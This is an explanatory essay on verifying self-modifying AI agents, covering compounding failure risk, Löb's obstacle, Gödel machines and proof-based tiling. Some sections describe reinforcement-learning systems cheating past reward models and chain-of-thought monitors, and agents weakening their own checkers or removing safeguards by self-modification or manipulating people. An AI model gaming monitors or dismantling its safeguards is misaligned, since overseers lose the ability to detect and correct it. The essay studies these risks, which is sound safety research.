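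Another option is to require a proof that covers every case, such as a proof that the planner avoids closed aisles on any map. A proof that the planner is 97% likely to be safe given the results of five trials is also permanently valid, but it doesn't establish how likely the planner is to be safe given all the available evidence.

Later research has looked at self-improving agents that reason about probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results on when agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time. This is progress on tiling, which is a separate problem from protecting a verifier against selective evidence. An agent could be willing to preserve its own design and still install a bad successor because its suggester left out relevant evidence.

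### When the monitor becomes part of the target

Most checks on current AI systems are not proofs. In reinforcement learning, developers often start with a crude test of whether the final answer is right, which gives the same reward to a system that solved the problem and one that cheated. To catch cheating, developers can add a learned reward model, a network trained to predict which behavior people would approve of. They can also add a monitor that reads the reasoning a system writes as it works.

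These additions catch a lot of obvious cheating, because a learned model can recognise forms of it that nobody wrote a rule against. But if their verdicts affect the reward, training pushes the system toward whatever satisfies the test, the reward model and the monitor. The reward model will misjudge some unfamiliar behaviour, and the monitor will miss some cheating because the reasoning behind it looks innocent. Training reinforces behaviour that benefits from these mistakes just as it reinforces good work, so developers can no longer assume that the monitor's error rate is the same as it was before training.

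Developers could keep training the monitor too, so that it improves as the system does. If the two were evenly matched, neither might gain a lasting advantage. But the system can get as many verdicts from the monitor as its developers have the compute to produce, while the monitor ultimately depends on people to say which ambiguous cases count as cheating, and people can label only so many. The monitor may learn far more from each human label than the system learns from each verdict, in which case it could keep up for a long time. Nobody has shown that this would continue as the systems get much more capable.

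Many failures have simpler causes. If developers give a system an impossible task, reward it only for the right answer and provide no way to report the problem, cheating is the only way to earn the reward. A monitor won't detect a break-in if it doesn't have the logs. Developers can fix both flaws without solving the deeper problem. If the system can report that a task is impossible and give evidence, such as a missing file, the checker can easily verify the report.

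It also helps to keep some verdicts out of training and use them only to decide whether to release a system. A monitor used this way is a veto, and it adds very little pressure if it rejects very little. But if developers respond to each rejection by changing something and trying again until a version passes, they are using the monitor to run a search. Suppose every version is bad and the monitor independently catches each one 99% of the time. After 69 versions, the chance that at least one has passed is 50%.

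A more direct remedy is to limit how hard the whole process selects. Quantilization does this by picking at random from, say, the top tenth of ordinary drafts instead of taking the best one. That is about 3.3 bits of selection, so no kind of hidden flaw can become more than ten times as common as it was among the ordinary drafts. If one draft in a billion would cause a disaster, at most one in a hundred million selected drafts would. But if one in twenty would, up to half of the selected drafts could, so selecting hard is only safe when the generator is already fairly reliable.

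## How the risk of failure adds up over many self-modifications

Limiting how hard a program selects keeps the risk of each replacement low, but the risk adds up because a self-improving agent makes many replacements. At their original error rates, the warehouse program and its checker install a bad planner in about 1.1 of every 100,000 replacements. If the program replaced its planner once a minute, it would have an even chance of installing at least one bad planner within 43 days.

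Let p be the chance that a step fails, given that every earlier step succeeded. If p is the same at each step, the chance of at least one failure in n steps is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each self-modification independently has a probability p of failure, the chance of at least one failure in n modifications is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to np when np is small. With p = 10⁻⁹ and a billion modifications, the chance is about 63%. Keeping it under 1% over the same billion modifications requires a p of about 10⁻¹¹. For any fixed p above zero, the chance of failure approaches 100% as the number of modifications grows.

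If the risk varies from step to step, the chance of getting through all n steps is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where each p is the chance of failing at that step after succeeding at all the earlier ones. If these risks never fall below some fixed level above zero, the agent is certain to fail eventually. If they shrink fast enough that their sum stays finite, it may never fail. Most of the disagreement about compounding risk is over which case applies to a self-improving agent.

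### A billion rewrites

Yudkowsky thought that most designs would leave a conditionally independent chance of failure at each step, meaning a fresh chance even if every earlier step had succeeded. Over a billion rewrites, even a small chance would make failure nearly certain. He concluded that researchers who would settle for a safety method with a 40% chance of working usually faced a chance of failure close to 100%, rather than 60%. They would only find this out by holding themselves to a higher standard.

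Testing can hardly meet that standard. To be 95% confident that a process produces a bad successor less than once in 10¹¹ times, engineers would have to examine about 300 billion of its successors without finding a bad one. That is 300 times as many as the agent would build in a billion steps.

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning, objected that some statistical methods give guarantees nearly as strong as proofs, with a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ or less. Yudkowsky asked how any method could do that for a general problem without trying 10¹⁰⁰ examples, and said that even that many would help only if they came from exactly the same distribution as the situations the agent would later face. Steinhardt answered that far fewer samples can show, with that much confidence, that two averages differ by at most 0.01. He added that if a problem had no structure that statistics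 could use, a proof would have nothing to use either.

Steinhardt was right about averages. About 1.2 million independent samples are enough to estimate the average of a score between 0 and 1 to within 0.01, with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of being wrong. But a planner that causes a disaster on one map in a thousand could still have an excellent average score, so being confident in the average doesn't rule out such disasters.

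Yudkowsky said he would accept a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per rewrite from any statistical technique whose assumptions were true. He knew only one way to get such numbers, which was to combine parts that rarely fail with a proof that the whole program still works if any one instruction goes wrong. Suppose such a program has 1,000 instructions and each fails independently with probability 10⁻¹⁵. The probability that at least one fails is about 10⁻¹², but the program can fail only if two or more do, which has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²⁵. This calculation also assumes that failures are independent, which could be false, since one fault in the chip might affect many instructions together.

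### One shared risk instead of a billion new ones

Proof appealed to Yudkowsky because a theorem is as reliable as the axioms it follows from. According to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, if the axioms are true, proofs add no significant new chance of failure at each step. *Tiling Agents*, a short reference entry on the subject, similarly explains that if all the agents share the same axioms, an agent can trust its successors if it can prove that whatever they conclude will be true.

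The axioms could still be false. But if every proof uses the same ones, the agent takes that risk once instead of a billion times. Compare an agent that runs a new risk of one in a million at each step with an agent whose only risk is a 1% chance that its axioms are false:

| Number of steps | Chance of failure with a new risk at each step | Chance of failure with one shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | at most 1% |
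| 10,000 | 1% | at most 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | at most 1% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | at most 1% |

For a short series of rewrites, the agent with doubtful axioms is in more danger. After about 10,000 steps, it is safer.

A panel of checkers is less reliable when its members make the same mistakes. Over a series of self-modifications, however, correlated mistakes do less harm than independent ones that happen equally often, because the failures are concentrated in a few runs and most runs have none.

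The modifications share the same risk only while the axioms stay the same. An agent that moves to a new kind of chip needs a new axiom about how that chip behaves, which could be false even if all the old axioms are true. If the agent added a million axioms over its billion steps, each with a one in 10,000 chance of being false, 100 of them would be false on average. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest for the early rewrites he had in mind, which take place inside a predictable computer.

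Hardware also adds some new risk. One commenter pointed out that even a theorem prover that uses no statistics will fail far more often than once in 10¹⁰⁰ times on ordinary machines. But random hardware faults are mostly independent, so running each check on several machines can make wrong results extremely rare.

### Risks that shrink

Another commenter objected that the risk at each step doesn't have to be tiny, provided it falls quickly enough. If the first rewrite has a 0.01 chance of failing, the second 0.001, the third 0.0001 and so on, the total chance of failure is under 2%, however many rewrites follow. (It is about 1.1%.)

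The risk of failure at each step has to fall faster than one might expect. If it is 0.01 at the first step, 0.01/2 at the second, 0.01/3 at the third and so on, the chance of at least one failure over a billion steps is about 19%. With no limit on the number of steps, eventual failure is certain.

One participant suggested that the risks might fall because people or less capable AIs could solve problems for the agent between rewrites, but doubted that these helpers would have enough time or could help enough. The original commenter compared the agent to the Chinese economy, which stagnated for a long time and then grew more and more dependably. The comparison shows that a complicated system can become more stable, but an economy can survive a bad decade, while the argument is about failures that can't be undone.

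A better reason to expect falling risks is that later successors will have more computing power and could use some of it for checking. Suppose the agent has a generator as good as the warehouse program's and a supply of checkers as good as the warehouse one. It could keep the total risk around 1% forever by holding the risk at step k to 0.006 divided by k². That would take three checkers at the thousandth step and nine at the billionth, so the number of checkers would grow very slowly. But the checkers would have to fail independently, and a blind spot common to all of them would keep the risk at each step from falling below some minimum.

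The agent must also want to make the extra effort. Another participant observed that its makers might have designed it to tolerate a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of corrupting its goals at each rewrite, to avoid wasting computing power on safety. It would then have about a 10% chance of corrupting its goals at least once in a billion rewrites, and would almost certainly do so in 100 billion.

Frequently replacing agents can keep the risk of failure from falling. *On economics of a s i agents* argues that an agent's failure rate declines as it works. If so, dividing a long plan among several agents is worse than having one agent retry, because every new agent starts at the high initial rate. Toby Ord's 2025 analysis had instead proposed that AI agents fail at a constant rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-hour task would have about a 25% chance of finishing a two-hour task and a 6% chance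 of finishing a four-hour one.

The same could happen to a self-improving agent if new code is most likely to fail soon after it goes live. Suppose the chance that a successor runs for t hours without failing is 0.5 to the power of √t. One successor then has a 25% chance of lasting four hours, but if the agent uses a new successor every hour, the chance that all four run without failing is only about 6%. Such an agent should replace itself less often, even if each replacement looks like an improvement.

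### One flaw or none

The failures may also share a cause. One commenter argued that flawed modifications can't be independent, because the agent either has a flaw in how it chooses modifications or doesn't, and if it does, the flaw will keep causing trouble. If the first ten modifications turn out well, a serious flaw becomes less likely, but ten successes are weak evidence against flaws that rarely show up.

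Suppose there is a 10% chance that a process has a flaw that spoils one in ten successors. After 100 good successors, the chance that the flaw exists falls to about three in a million. If the flaw instead spoils only one successor in a million, the chance that it exists stays at almost exactly 10% after 100 good successors. If it does exist, it would produce about 1,000 bad successors over a billion steps. The chance of any failure over those steps is still about 10%, rather than nearly 100%, because there is a 90% chance that the flaw doesn't exist.

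This is a sound objection to multiplying every risk by the number of steps. But it doesn't contradict Yudkowsky, who wanted a process whose risk behaves this way. The disagreement is over whether a process that doesn't use proofs could have a good chance of containing no such flaw. If the process makes a new judgment about each successor, having no flaw means being right a billion times in different circumstances. We would need a lot of evidence to give that a 90% chance.

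### A bound that holds for any number of steps

Steinhardt proposed using martingales to get a lasting guarantee. A martingale is a quantity that changes at random but whose expected next value, given what has happened so far, equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. The proposal balances every possible step toward failure with a possible step away from it, which can limit the total risk over a very long time even though every step involves chance.

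Other participants couldn't see what quantity he had in mind, so Fallenstein worked out an example. Imagine a civilization that controls a fraction X(t) of the universe's resources at time t. X is between 0 and 1, and if it ever reaches 0, it stays there. Suppose the civilization finds a strategy that keeps the expected value of X at any later time t′ at least as high as its present value. Since X is never more than 1, its expected value can't be more than the probability that it is above 0. Given what the civilization knows at time t, this means:

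X(t) ≤ E[X(t′)] ≤ P(X(t′) > 0)

Because this is true for every later time and a civilization that has lost everything can't recover, the chance that it never loses everything is at least X(t). To apply this to AI, Fallenstein replaced the share of resources with some measure of the AI's quality that reaches 0 only in a catastrophe. If the measure starts at 0.99 and its expected value never falls, the AI has at least a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe forever.

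A constant risk can't satisfy this condition for long. If each step has a one in a billion chance of reducing the measure to 0, the measure must rise slightly after each success to make up for it. Starting from 0.99, it would reach its maximum of 1 after about ten million steps and couldn't rise any further. The bound therefore applies only if the risks shrink, so it doesn't get around Yudkowsky's argument about constant risks.

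Fallenstein suspected that the proposal restated the problem instead of solving it. One can make this precise by letting X be the AI's actual chance of never failing, given everything that has happened so far. X is always a martingale, and it drops to 0 if the AI fails. So a suitable measure that starts at 0.99 exists exactly when the AI has at least a 99% chance of never failing, which is what people originally wanted to know.

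Steinhardt answered that restating a problem can suggest ways to solve it. For example, an AI could take a risk only if it expected to learn something that would reduce later risks by at least as much. It would keep a single score combining the danger to humanity with its own ignorance of the world and of what people want, and it would never take an action that raised the expected score.

Restatements like this are useful when someone can calculate the measure one step at a time. Suppose a gambler starts with $100 and bets $1 at a time, winning 51% of the bets. With m dollars left, the quantity 1 − (49/51)^m is a martingale. It starts at about 0.98, so the gambler has at least a 98% chance of never going broke, even if the game goes on forever. Any bet can lose, but the winnings tend to build up a reserve that makes ruin less and less likely.

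Insurers use ruin theory to analyse the same problem, with premiums in place of winnings. *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, by Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers, uses ideas from ruin theory to define how well a self-improving agent performs over an unlimited time, by giving the agent outcomes to avoid. A reserve only protects against losses that come in small amounts, though, so saving more makes no difference if one bad rewrite can take everything.

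It was also unclear where an AI would get trustworthy probabilities for its score. One participant argued that testing could supply them only if each new case resembled the old ones, since any change of circumstances would break the guarantee. Steinhardt replied that not all statistical tests need independent samples from an unchanging distribution. That is true, but they all need some assumption connecting past cases to future ones. Steinhardt's criterion also required well-calibrated beliefs, since an overconfident AI could follow the rule by its own calculations while its real chance of survival fell.

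### An emulated human who edits himself

Fallenstein tried to locate the disagreement with a thought experiment. Suppose there is a whole-brain emulation of Steinhardt, a computer program that reproduces the workings of his brain. To save the world, the emulation tries to make itself superintelligent through billions of mostly small changes while keeping its values. It decides which changes are safe using careful but imperfect human reasoning, and later using reasoning that is better than human.

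Fallenstein expected one of two results. The emulation might end up with very different values or stop working. Or it might think hard about how confident it needed to be in each change, realise that ordinary reasoning could not make it that confident, and decide against making a billion changes. Formally verified proofs were the only way Fallenstein knew for a human to be confident enough about most of the changes.

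Steinhardt didn't think the safety of emulations was their main disagreement. Fallenstein suggested that Steinhardt's view was instead that human reasoning may not be safe enough for this purpose, but that its existence makes it likely that some similar kind of reasoning is. Steinhardt mostly agreed. Fallenstein thought this possible but not very likely, and wondered how anyone would find such reasoning.

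The second result in the thought experiment still leaves the emulation room to improve itself. If it is right about 9,999 changes in 10,000 and accepts a 1% risk overall, it can make about 100 changes. It could choose the most valuable ones, and one of them could be a better way of checking the next hundred. This only works if the risk depends on the number of decisions. If it depends on the number of lines of code changed, combining ten million small edits into one large edit doesn't make them safer.

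Many changes also can't cause a catastrophe, and Yudkowsky's objection to testing didn't apply to those. If only one change in a million can cause one, a billion changes include 1,000 dangerous ones. Each of these could have a 10⁻⁵ chance of failing for a total risk of 1%, instead of the 10⁻¹¹ required if all billion were dangerous. The agent would have to know which changes were dangerous, and a mistake about that would be dangerous too.

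### Drift from the parent and drift from the original

A line of successors can also go wrong without any step that looks like a failure. Suppose the warehouse planner keeps the robot at least 100 centimetres away from people, and the checker approves a new planner if it reduces this minimum distance by no more than one millimetre. Every approval could be correct by this rule, and the minimum distance could still be zero after 1,000 replacements.

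In general, if each successor may differ from its parent by up to ε, the successor after n steps may differ from the original by up to nε. If the checker compares each successor with the original instead, the difference never exceeds ε, so the robot would always stay at least 99.9 centimetres away.

Drift is much slower if the changes are random, because many of them cancel out. A thousand random changes of one millimetre up or down typically add up to about three centimetres. But planners that pass closer to people can take shorter routes, so a program that selects for speed will keep using the allowance for small errors to reduce the distance.

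Comparing successors with the original prevents the agent from improving any property the comparison protects, even one the original got wrong. If the original planner kept the robot 100 centimetres from people when 150 would have been right, a checker that allows only a one-millimetre difference will keep rejecting the better distance. It is therefore best to compare only the properties that should stay the same and let everything else, including speed, change freely.

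It may also become hard to compare successors with the original. Suppose the warehouse changes its map format twice, and each time someone translates the original rule about distances into the new format. If each translation starts from the previous one, small errors can build up, and the checker is again comparing successors with a standard that drifts. Translating from the first version every time avoids this, as long as someone still understands that version.

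A compromise is to update the reference periodically. If the checker adopts the latest planner as its new reference every 100 generations, the distance can shrink by at most one centimetre over 1,000 generations, instead of a metre. This gives the agent some room to change, and people can inspect ten new references much more carefully than 1,000 planners.

### When later successors can repair earlier errors

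A critic of Yudkowsky's argument objected that a bug need not survive a billion modifications. The fourth or tenth generation might fix a problem that the original designers couldn't solve, so a half-finished agent might correct itself as it learned more about its purpose. If so, the chance of at least one error would be the wrong thing to calculate.

Other participants answered that the agent might not be able to see the bug. If the flaw is in the code that decides what counts as a bug, the agent may leave it alone or add more like it. One of them also distinguished learning a purpose from adopting it. An agent can learn what its makers intended, just as it can learn the mass of the Moon, but this knowledge won't change what it tries to do unless it already aims to follow their intentions. The agent might correct errors in its reasoning because they hinder its pursuit of its goal, but having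 the wrong goal doesn't hinder that pursuit.

How much repair helps depends on whether any damage is permanent. Suppose each step has a one in 1,000 chance of damaging a working agent, and a damaged agent has a 10% chance of repairing itself at each step. If it can always be repaired, the agent will be damaged about 1% of the time, no matter how long it runs. Now suppose a damaged agent also has a one in 1,000 chance at each step of becoming impossible to repair. On average, the agent reaches that point after about 102,000 steps, compared with 2,000 if it could not repair itself. Repair makes the agent last about fifty times longer, but permanent failure is still eventually certain.

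A similar proposal is to divide control among several agents, so that the others can restrain and restore any agent that goes wrong. If any two of three agents can restore the third before the year ends, the group fails only when at least two go wrong in the same year. If each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of going wrong in a given year, and their failures are independent, that happens about three times in a million years. But three copies of one agent would probably share its flaws, so they could all go wrong together.

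### When the checker is copied too

Comparing a successor with the original and repairing it both require a checker that still works. If the checker is part of the agent, each successor gets its own copy, and the copy may be worse. Agents can also damage their checkers on purpose. Demski and colleagues warn that building an AI with good properties at the start is not enough, because it might later have a motive to remove its safeguards by modifying itself or manipulating people.

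Even accidental damage to the checker can greatly increase the risk of installing a bad planner. With a checker that never changes, the warehouse program has an even chance of installing at least one bad planner within about 62,000 replacements. If each replacement also has a one in 10,000 chance of breaking the checker, after which it passes everything, the program reaches an even chance after about 7,200 replacements. In the long run, one installed planner in 1,000 is bad, the same rate as with no checker.

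A checker can also weaken gradually if it has to approve changes to itself. A slightly more lenient version will accept some changes that the old one would have rejected, including changes that make it more lenient still. A stricter version rejects more changes, including further changes to the checker, so strictness doesn't build on itself in the same way. The process is therefore biased toward leniency, even if the generator proposes stricter and more lenient checkers equally often.

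Accidental errors in copying the checker are easy to prevent. The program can keep a short digital fingerprint of the checker and compare every copy with it, which almost certainly reveals any random change. But this only works while the checker stays the same. If the successors become too complicated for the old checker to judge, someone has to write a new one, and the old fingerprint can't show whether the new checker is any good.

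## Proof as the check, and the obstacle from Löb's theorem

One way to deal with a checker that successors outgrow is to let the agent replace it like any other part of its code, provided the agent first proves that the replacement is an improvement. Schmidhuber (2003) described such a machine in *Gödel Machines*. The machine's software includes a complete description of itself, so he named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how formulas about numbers can describe themselves.

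### A machine that proves its rewrites useful

A Gödel machine starts with two programs. One acts in the world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for ways to rewrite the software, including the searcher itself. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, how the environment may behave, and the utility of each possible future. Utility could be the total reward expected over the rest of the machine's life.

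The search goes as follows:

1. The searcher runs many small programs in turn, each with a short time limit. Each program may propose a rewrite and build up a proof about it.
2. A program can add a line to its proof only through a few built-in instructions, such as one that copies an axiom and one that applies a rule of logic to earlier lines. None of them can add an invalid line, so a badly written program just wastes time.
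3. Another instruction checks whether the last line is a target theorem, which has the form u(switch to the rewrite at time t₁) > u(do not switch at time t₁), where u is utility.
4. If it is, and enough time remains before t₁, the machine hands control to the rewrite. If no program succeeds, the searcher doubles the time limits, adds longer programs and tries again.

Not switching means continuing to search, so the right-hand side already includes the value of any better rewrite the searcher might find later. The machine therefore has to prove that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber's example is an agent with an empty fridge at 8 p.m. when the shops close at 8:30. It should set off at once and work out the details of the route later, because the shops might close before it finds the best route.

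A rewrite can change anything in the software. It may speed up the searcher, replace the axioms with more convenient ones that follow from them, or even change the utility function, if the new one is better by the old one's standard. If the best strategy is to repeat one rewarding action forever, the machine may delete the searcher to save time. The initial checker therefore controls only the first rewrite, and afterwards the machine has whatever checker that rewrite left in place, if any.

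This raises the worry that a later rewrite could ruin the machine. Schmidhuber answers that the first proof covers later rewrites, because utility includes everything that happens afterward, so a rewrite that led to ruin would score badly. He is right if the machine finds such a proof and its axioms are true. His theorem that every rewrite is the best available assumes only that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can be false. If the warehouse program had the false axiom that aisles close only between shifts, it might prove that the planner that reads the list once a day is an excellent replacement.

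Finding the proofs is another problem. Some useful rewrites have no proof from the given axioms, so the machine has to ignore them. Others have a proof that takes impractically long to find. If a 100-bit program could write the proof, the initial searcher might need around 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as long as that program would take alone. A rewrite could make the searcher faster, but the machine would first have to find the proof for that rewrite with the slow searcher.

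Schmidhuber suggested that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines is worth the small effort. But a faster searcher is better only if the rewrites it finds are good. To show that they will be good, the machine has to show that whatever its future self proves about them will be true.

### A successor too clever to predict

The machine can't avoid this problem by predicting and checking every rewrite its future self would make. An agent that could predict a smarter successor in such detail would already be as smart as the successor. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, calls this the Vingean principle, after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. An agent therefore has to reason about smarter successors abstractly.

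Programmers already do this. The people who wrote Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, couldn't work out all its moves in their heads, or they would have been world-class players themselves. But they knew from the code that it chose moves to win. Similarly, the warehouse program may establish that its successor only uses routes it has proved safe, without predicting which routes those will be.

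The usual model of rational choice, in which an agent maximises expected utility, leaves out this kind of reasoning. In the textbook version, the agent works out the best choice at the last decision it could ever face, then moves back one decision at a time. By the time it chooses its first action, it has also computed everything its successors will do. MIRI therefore favoured models in which agents use formal proofs to reason about successors, though it thought real agents were unlikely to act only on proofs.

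How much this matters depends on how well the first agent reasons. If it reasoned as well as a good research team in every field, its successors would be about as safe as anything that team could build, which is the argument for reliable self-generation. If it reasons well only in most cases, it makes sense to verify its reasoning about self-modification separately, because every later version depends on that reasoning.

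### The missing premise

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, studied an agent with an untrusted generator and a fallback action, such as doing nothing. The generator proposes an action, which can be building a successor, together with a proof that it is at least as good as the fallback. The agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the fallback otherwise. If everything the agent's axioms prove is true, the agent never does worse than the fallback, whatever the generator proposes.

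Suppose such an agent, A1, wants to build a successor of the same design, A0. Both use the same proof system T, and both have the goal of keeping the robot out of closed aisles. A0 takes an action b only if it has a proof in T that b achieves the goal. If it finds none, it leaves the robot in its dock, which A1 can easily show to be safe. A1 can't foresee the other actions A0 will take, so it tries to cover them all with one argument:

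1. If A0 takes action b, then T proves that b achieves the goal.
2. If T proves that b achieves the goal, then b achieves the goal.
3. So if A0 takes action b, then b achieves the goal.

A1 can prove line 1 by examining A0's code, and line 3 follows from the other two. But A1 acts only on proofs in T, so it needs T to prove line 2 for every action. T can't do this, even though line 2 looks obvious and anyone who trusts T believes it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

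### What Löb's theorem rules out

Write □φ for "T proves φ". Löb's theorem applies to any proof system T that includes basic arithmetic:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

In words, T can prove that its own proofs of a statement would be reliable only if it can already prove the statement.

The proof is short given Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a system of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add the negation of φ to T as an axiom. The enlarged system proves that φ is false, so it also proves that T doesn't prove φ. But if T doesn't prove φ, adding the negation of φ can't cause a contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it is therefore inconsistent. Since adding the negation of φ to T causes a contradiction, T proves φ.

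Line 2 has the form □φ → φ, where φ is "b achieves the goal". T can therefore prove line 2 for a particular action only if it can prove outright that the action achieves the goal. This doesn't help A1, which needed line 2 to cover actions it couldn't examine in advance.

Adding line 2 as an axiom is worse. By Löb's theorem, a system with this axiom about its own proofs would prove that every action achieves the goal, so an agent using it could justify any action, including driving down a closed aisle. In the model Fallenstein and Soares used, the system would prove that the successor's fallback is the worst policy, since every alternative would be provably at least as good.

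The obstacle arises when the successor will make further decisions by the same kind of reasoning as its parent. But a planner that only computes routes doesn't act on its own proofs, so the warehouse program can prove directly from the planner's code that the planner avoids closed aisles.

### The button that nobody presses

The obstacle is more than a technicality, because a trick that restores line 2 could allow too much trust. Fallenstein and Soares's procrastination paradox is an example of what too much trust can do.

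An agent's only goal is to press a button at some point. Each day it can press the button or leave it until tomorrow, when it will have the same code and face the same choice. It reasons that tomorrow it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will still get pressed later. Either way the goal is achieved, so it concludes that it can safely wait. It reasons the same way every day and never presses the button.

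Every agent in this sequence trusts the next one, and nothing outside the sequence justifies the trust. An agent that reasons in ordinary mathematics can't use this trust to justify waiting, because it can't prove that what it proves tomorrow will be true. If its fallback is to press the button, it therefore presses it today. The obstacle prevents this disastrous kind of delay as well as good rewrites, so any way around it has to allow good rewrites without bringing back the delay.

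### Seven rewrites or an endless descent

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give the parent a stronger proof system than its successor. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can then prove line 2 for a successor that uses T₆.

But each successor can prove less than its parent. An agent that starts at T₇ reaches T₀ after seven rewrites and can't approve another successor by this argument. Starting at T₁₀₀₀ would allow 1,000 rewrites, but somebody has to choose that number in advance. Adding many axioms isn't in itself a reason for doubt, because anyone who believes that the theorems of ZFC are true has reason to accept them all.

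Fallenstein and Soares describe a more promising, infinite sequence of proof systems. All of them prove only truths, and each can show that the next is right about statements that some property holds at every step, where a computer can check each step. "The robot never enters a closed aisle" can take this form, but "The robot eventually delivers every parcel" can't, because a parcel might still arrive however long it has been waiting. The restriction also excludes the button argument, which is about something that happens eventually.

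Many comparisons between plans fit the restriction if later rewards count for less. Suppose each day counts half as much as the day before, so everything after the tenth day is worth at most 1/1,024 of the maximum total. Then "the new plan is at least as good as the old one" becomes a series of checks, one for each pair of stopping dates. In each check, the new plan's reward up to its stopping date, plus the most it could still earn, must be at least the old plan's reward up to its own stopping date. Fallenstein and Soares show that an agent can use this to justify an unlimited series of rewrites, if the rewards and discounts are computable.

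Each successor is still weaker than its parent. The parent can prove that the successor is consistent, which the successor can't prove about itself, so every generation loses at least one theorem. The lost theorems may have nothing to do with warehouses, but a design that loses some of its reasoning power at every rewrite is an odd basis for self-improvement.

### A horizon that moves with the agent

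Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism lets every generation use the same proof system. In this system, κ stands for an unspecified whole number. The system has the extra axiom that if κ is greater than 0 and the system proves a statement about κ, then the statement is true of κ − 1.

On day t, an agent acts only if it can prove that the robot will stay out of closed aisles through day t + κ. Suppose A1 wants to build A0 on day 1, and A0 will take over on day 2. A0 will act only if it can prove that the robot is safe through day 2 + κ. The axiom lets A1 conclude the same statement with κ − 1 in place of κ, so the robot is safe through day 2 + κ − 1, or day 1 + κ, which is what A1 had to prove. If κ is 0, the axiom doesn't apply, but A1 then only has to prove that the robot is safe on day 1.

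The axiom is harmless because it always refers to a smaller value of κ. If κ is 0, it has no effect. If κ is 1, it relies only on the system's theorems being true when κ is 0, and so on. The system can't prove that κ is greater than 0, since it would then prove its own consistency.

The agent gives up any proof that the robot will be safe forever. The agent's makers can see that the axiom is true for every value of κ and conclude that the whole line of successors is safe on every day, but the agent itself can't. The method also doesn't work for goals that only have to be achieved eventually, and it depends on the timing of the handover. If A0 took over on day 1 as well, the axiom would guarantee safety only through day κ, one day short of what A1 needs.

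### Probabilities instead of proofs

Christiano and several colleagues, including Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, tried to avoid the obstacle by giving every statement a probability, including statements about those probabilities. Their system is almost certain about itself. For any numbers a and b:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

If the system gives a statement a probability of 0.7, for example, it is certain that this probability is between 0.69 and 0.71, but it may be uncertain whether the figure is exactly 0.7. This uncertainty prevents the usual contradictions. The system gives the statement "this statement has a probability below one half" a probability of exactly one half, and considers it equally likely that this figure is one half or very slightly less.

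This gives up exact self-knowledge, which seems a small loss. It is also impractical, because no program could compute all these probabilities. Most seriously, Fallenstein and Soares report that the procrastination paradox comes back in almost the same form. The system trusts its later reasoning enough to put off pressing the button forever.

### Acting on what is provable

A1 might not need line 2 if its makers changed the rule for when it may act. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, considers a machine that may perform an action once it has proved a condition C. The machine builds an assistant to look for a proof in the same proof system. When the assistant reports success, the machine knows that C is provable but can't conclude that C is true. It has to go through the assistant's proof line by line, although it already knows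 that every line will be correct.

One remedy is to let the machine act if it proves either C or "C is provable". It could then rely on the assistant, and could also act when it has shown that a proof exists but is too long to write out. Weaver gives two cases that this rule doesn't cover. The machine may prove "either C is true or C is provable" without being able to prove either half. Or C may be a claim about every number, and the machine may prove that each instance is provable without being able to prove the general claim.

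No choice of axioms removes the second gap, as the claim "n does not encode a proof that 0 = 1" shows. If n doesn't encode such a proof, a mechanical check confirms this. If it does, the system is inconsistent and proves everything, including the claim. So the system can prove that every instance is provable. If it could infer from this that the claim holds for every n, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

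Weaver's solution is to add a notion of assertibility. A statement is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it. The system can always go from a statement to "this statement is assertible", but it has no general rule for going back. It can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. Both hard cases then work. From "C is true or provable", the machine can conclude that C is assertible, because either one implies it. And if every instance of a general claim is assertible, so is the claim.

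The makers can therefore let the machine act on any condition it proves to be assertible. Weaver shows that this is safe for conditions in arithmetic: if the original axioms are true, the extended system never proves that a false condition is assertible, or that its assertibility is assertible, and so on. The makers, rather than the machine, infer "true" from "assertible" when they write the rule. They also have to believe the original axioms, since the machine can't establish their truth.

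### What an outside verifier changes

An external verifier that also reasons in T can't prove line 2 any more than A1 could. It needs a stronger system, such as T plus the axiom that T's theorems are true, to complete the argument for A0. The extra axiom adds little risk, because it is false only if T proves something false, and in that case A0 would be unsafe anyway.

Such a verifier can use a single proof to certify an endless line of successors that keep to T, and it needs only one extra axiom to do so. Suppose each agent hands over only to agents that follow the same rules, and otherwise takes only actions it has proved safe in T. The first agent follows these rules, and any agent that follows them hands over only to another that does, so every agent in the line follows them. Every action therefore has a safety proof in T, and the verifier can conclude that every action is safe.

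The difficulty returns if the verifier needs replacing. It can't prove that a new verifier with the same stronger system will always be right, for the same reason that A1 couldn't vouch for A0. A third, still stronger verifier could prove this, but the engineers would then have to trust the third one. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) ran into this problem with HOL, a logic for computer-checked proofs. An outer copy of HOL, with an extra assumption about very large infinite sets, could justify conclusions that an inner copy reached. The inner copy couldn't use that assumption again to justify further conclusions of the same kind. They therefore also implemented model polymorphism, a related method that allows this kind of reasoning several times when verifying a system that replaces itself.

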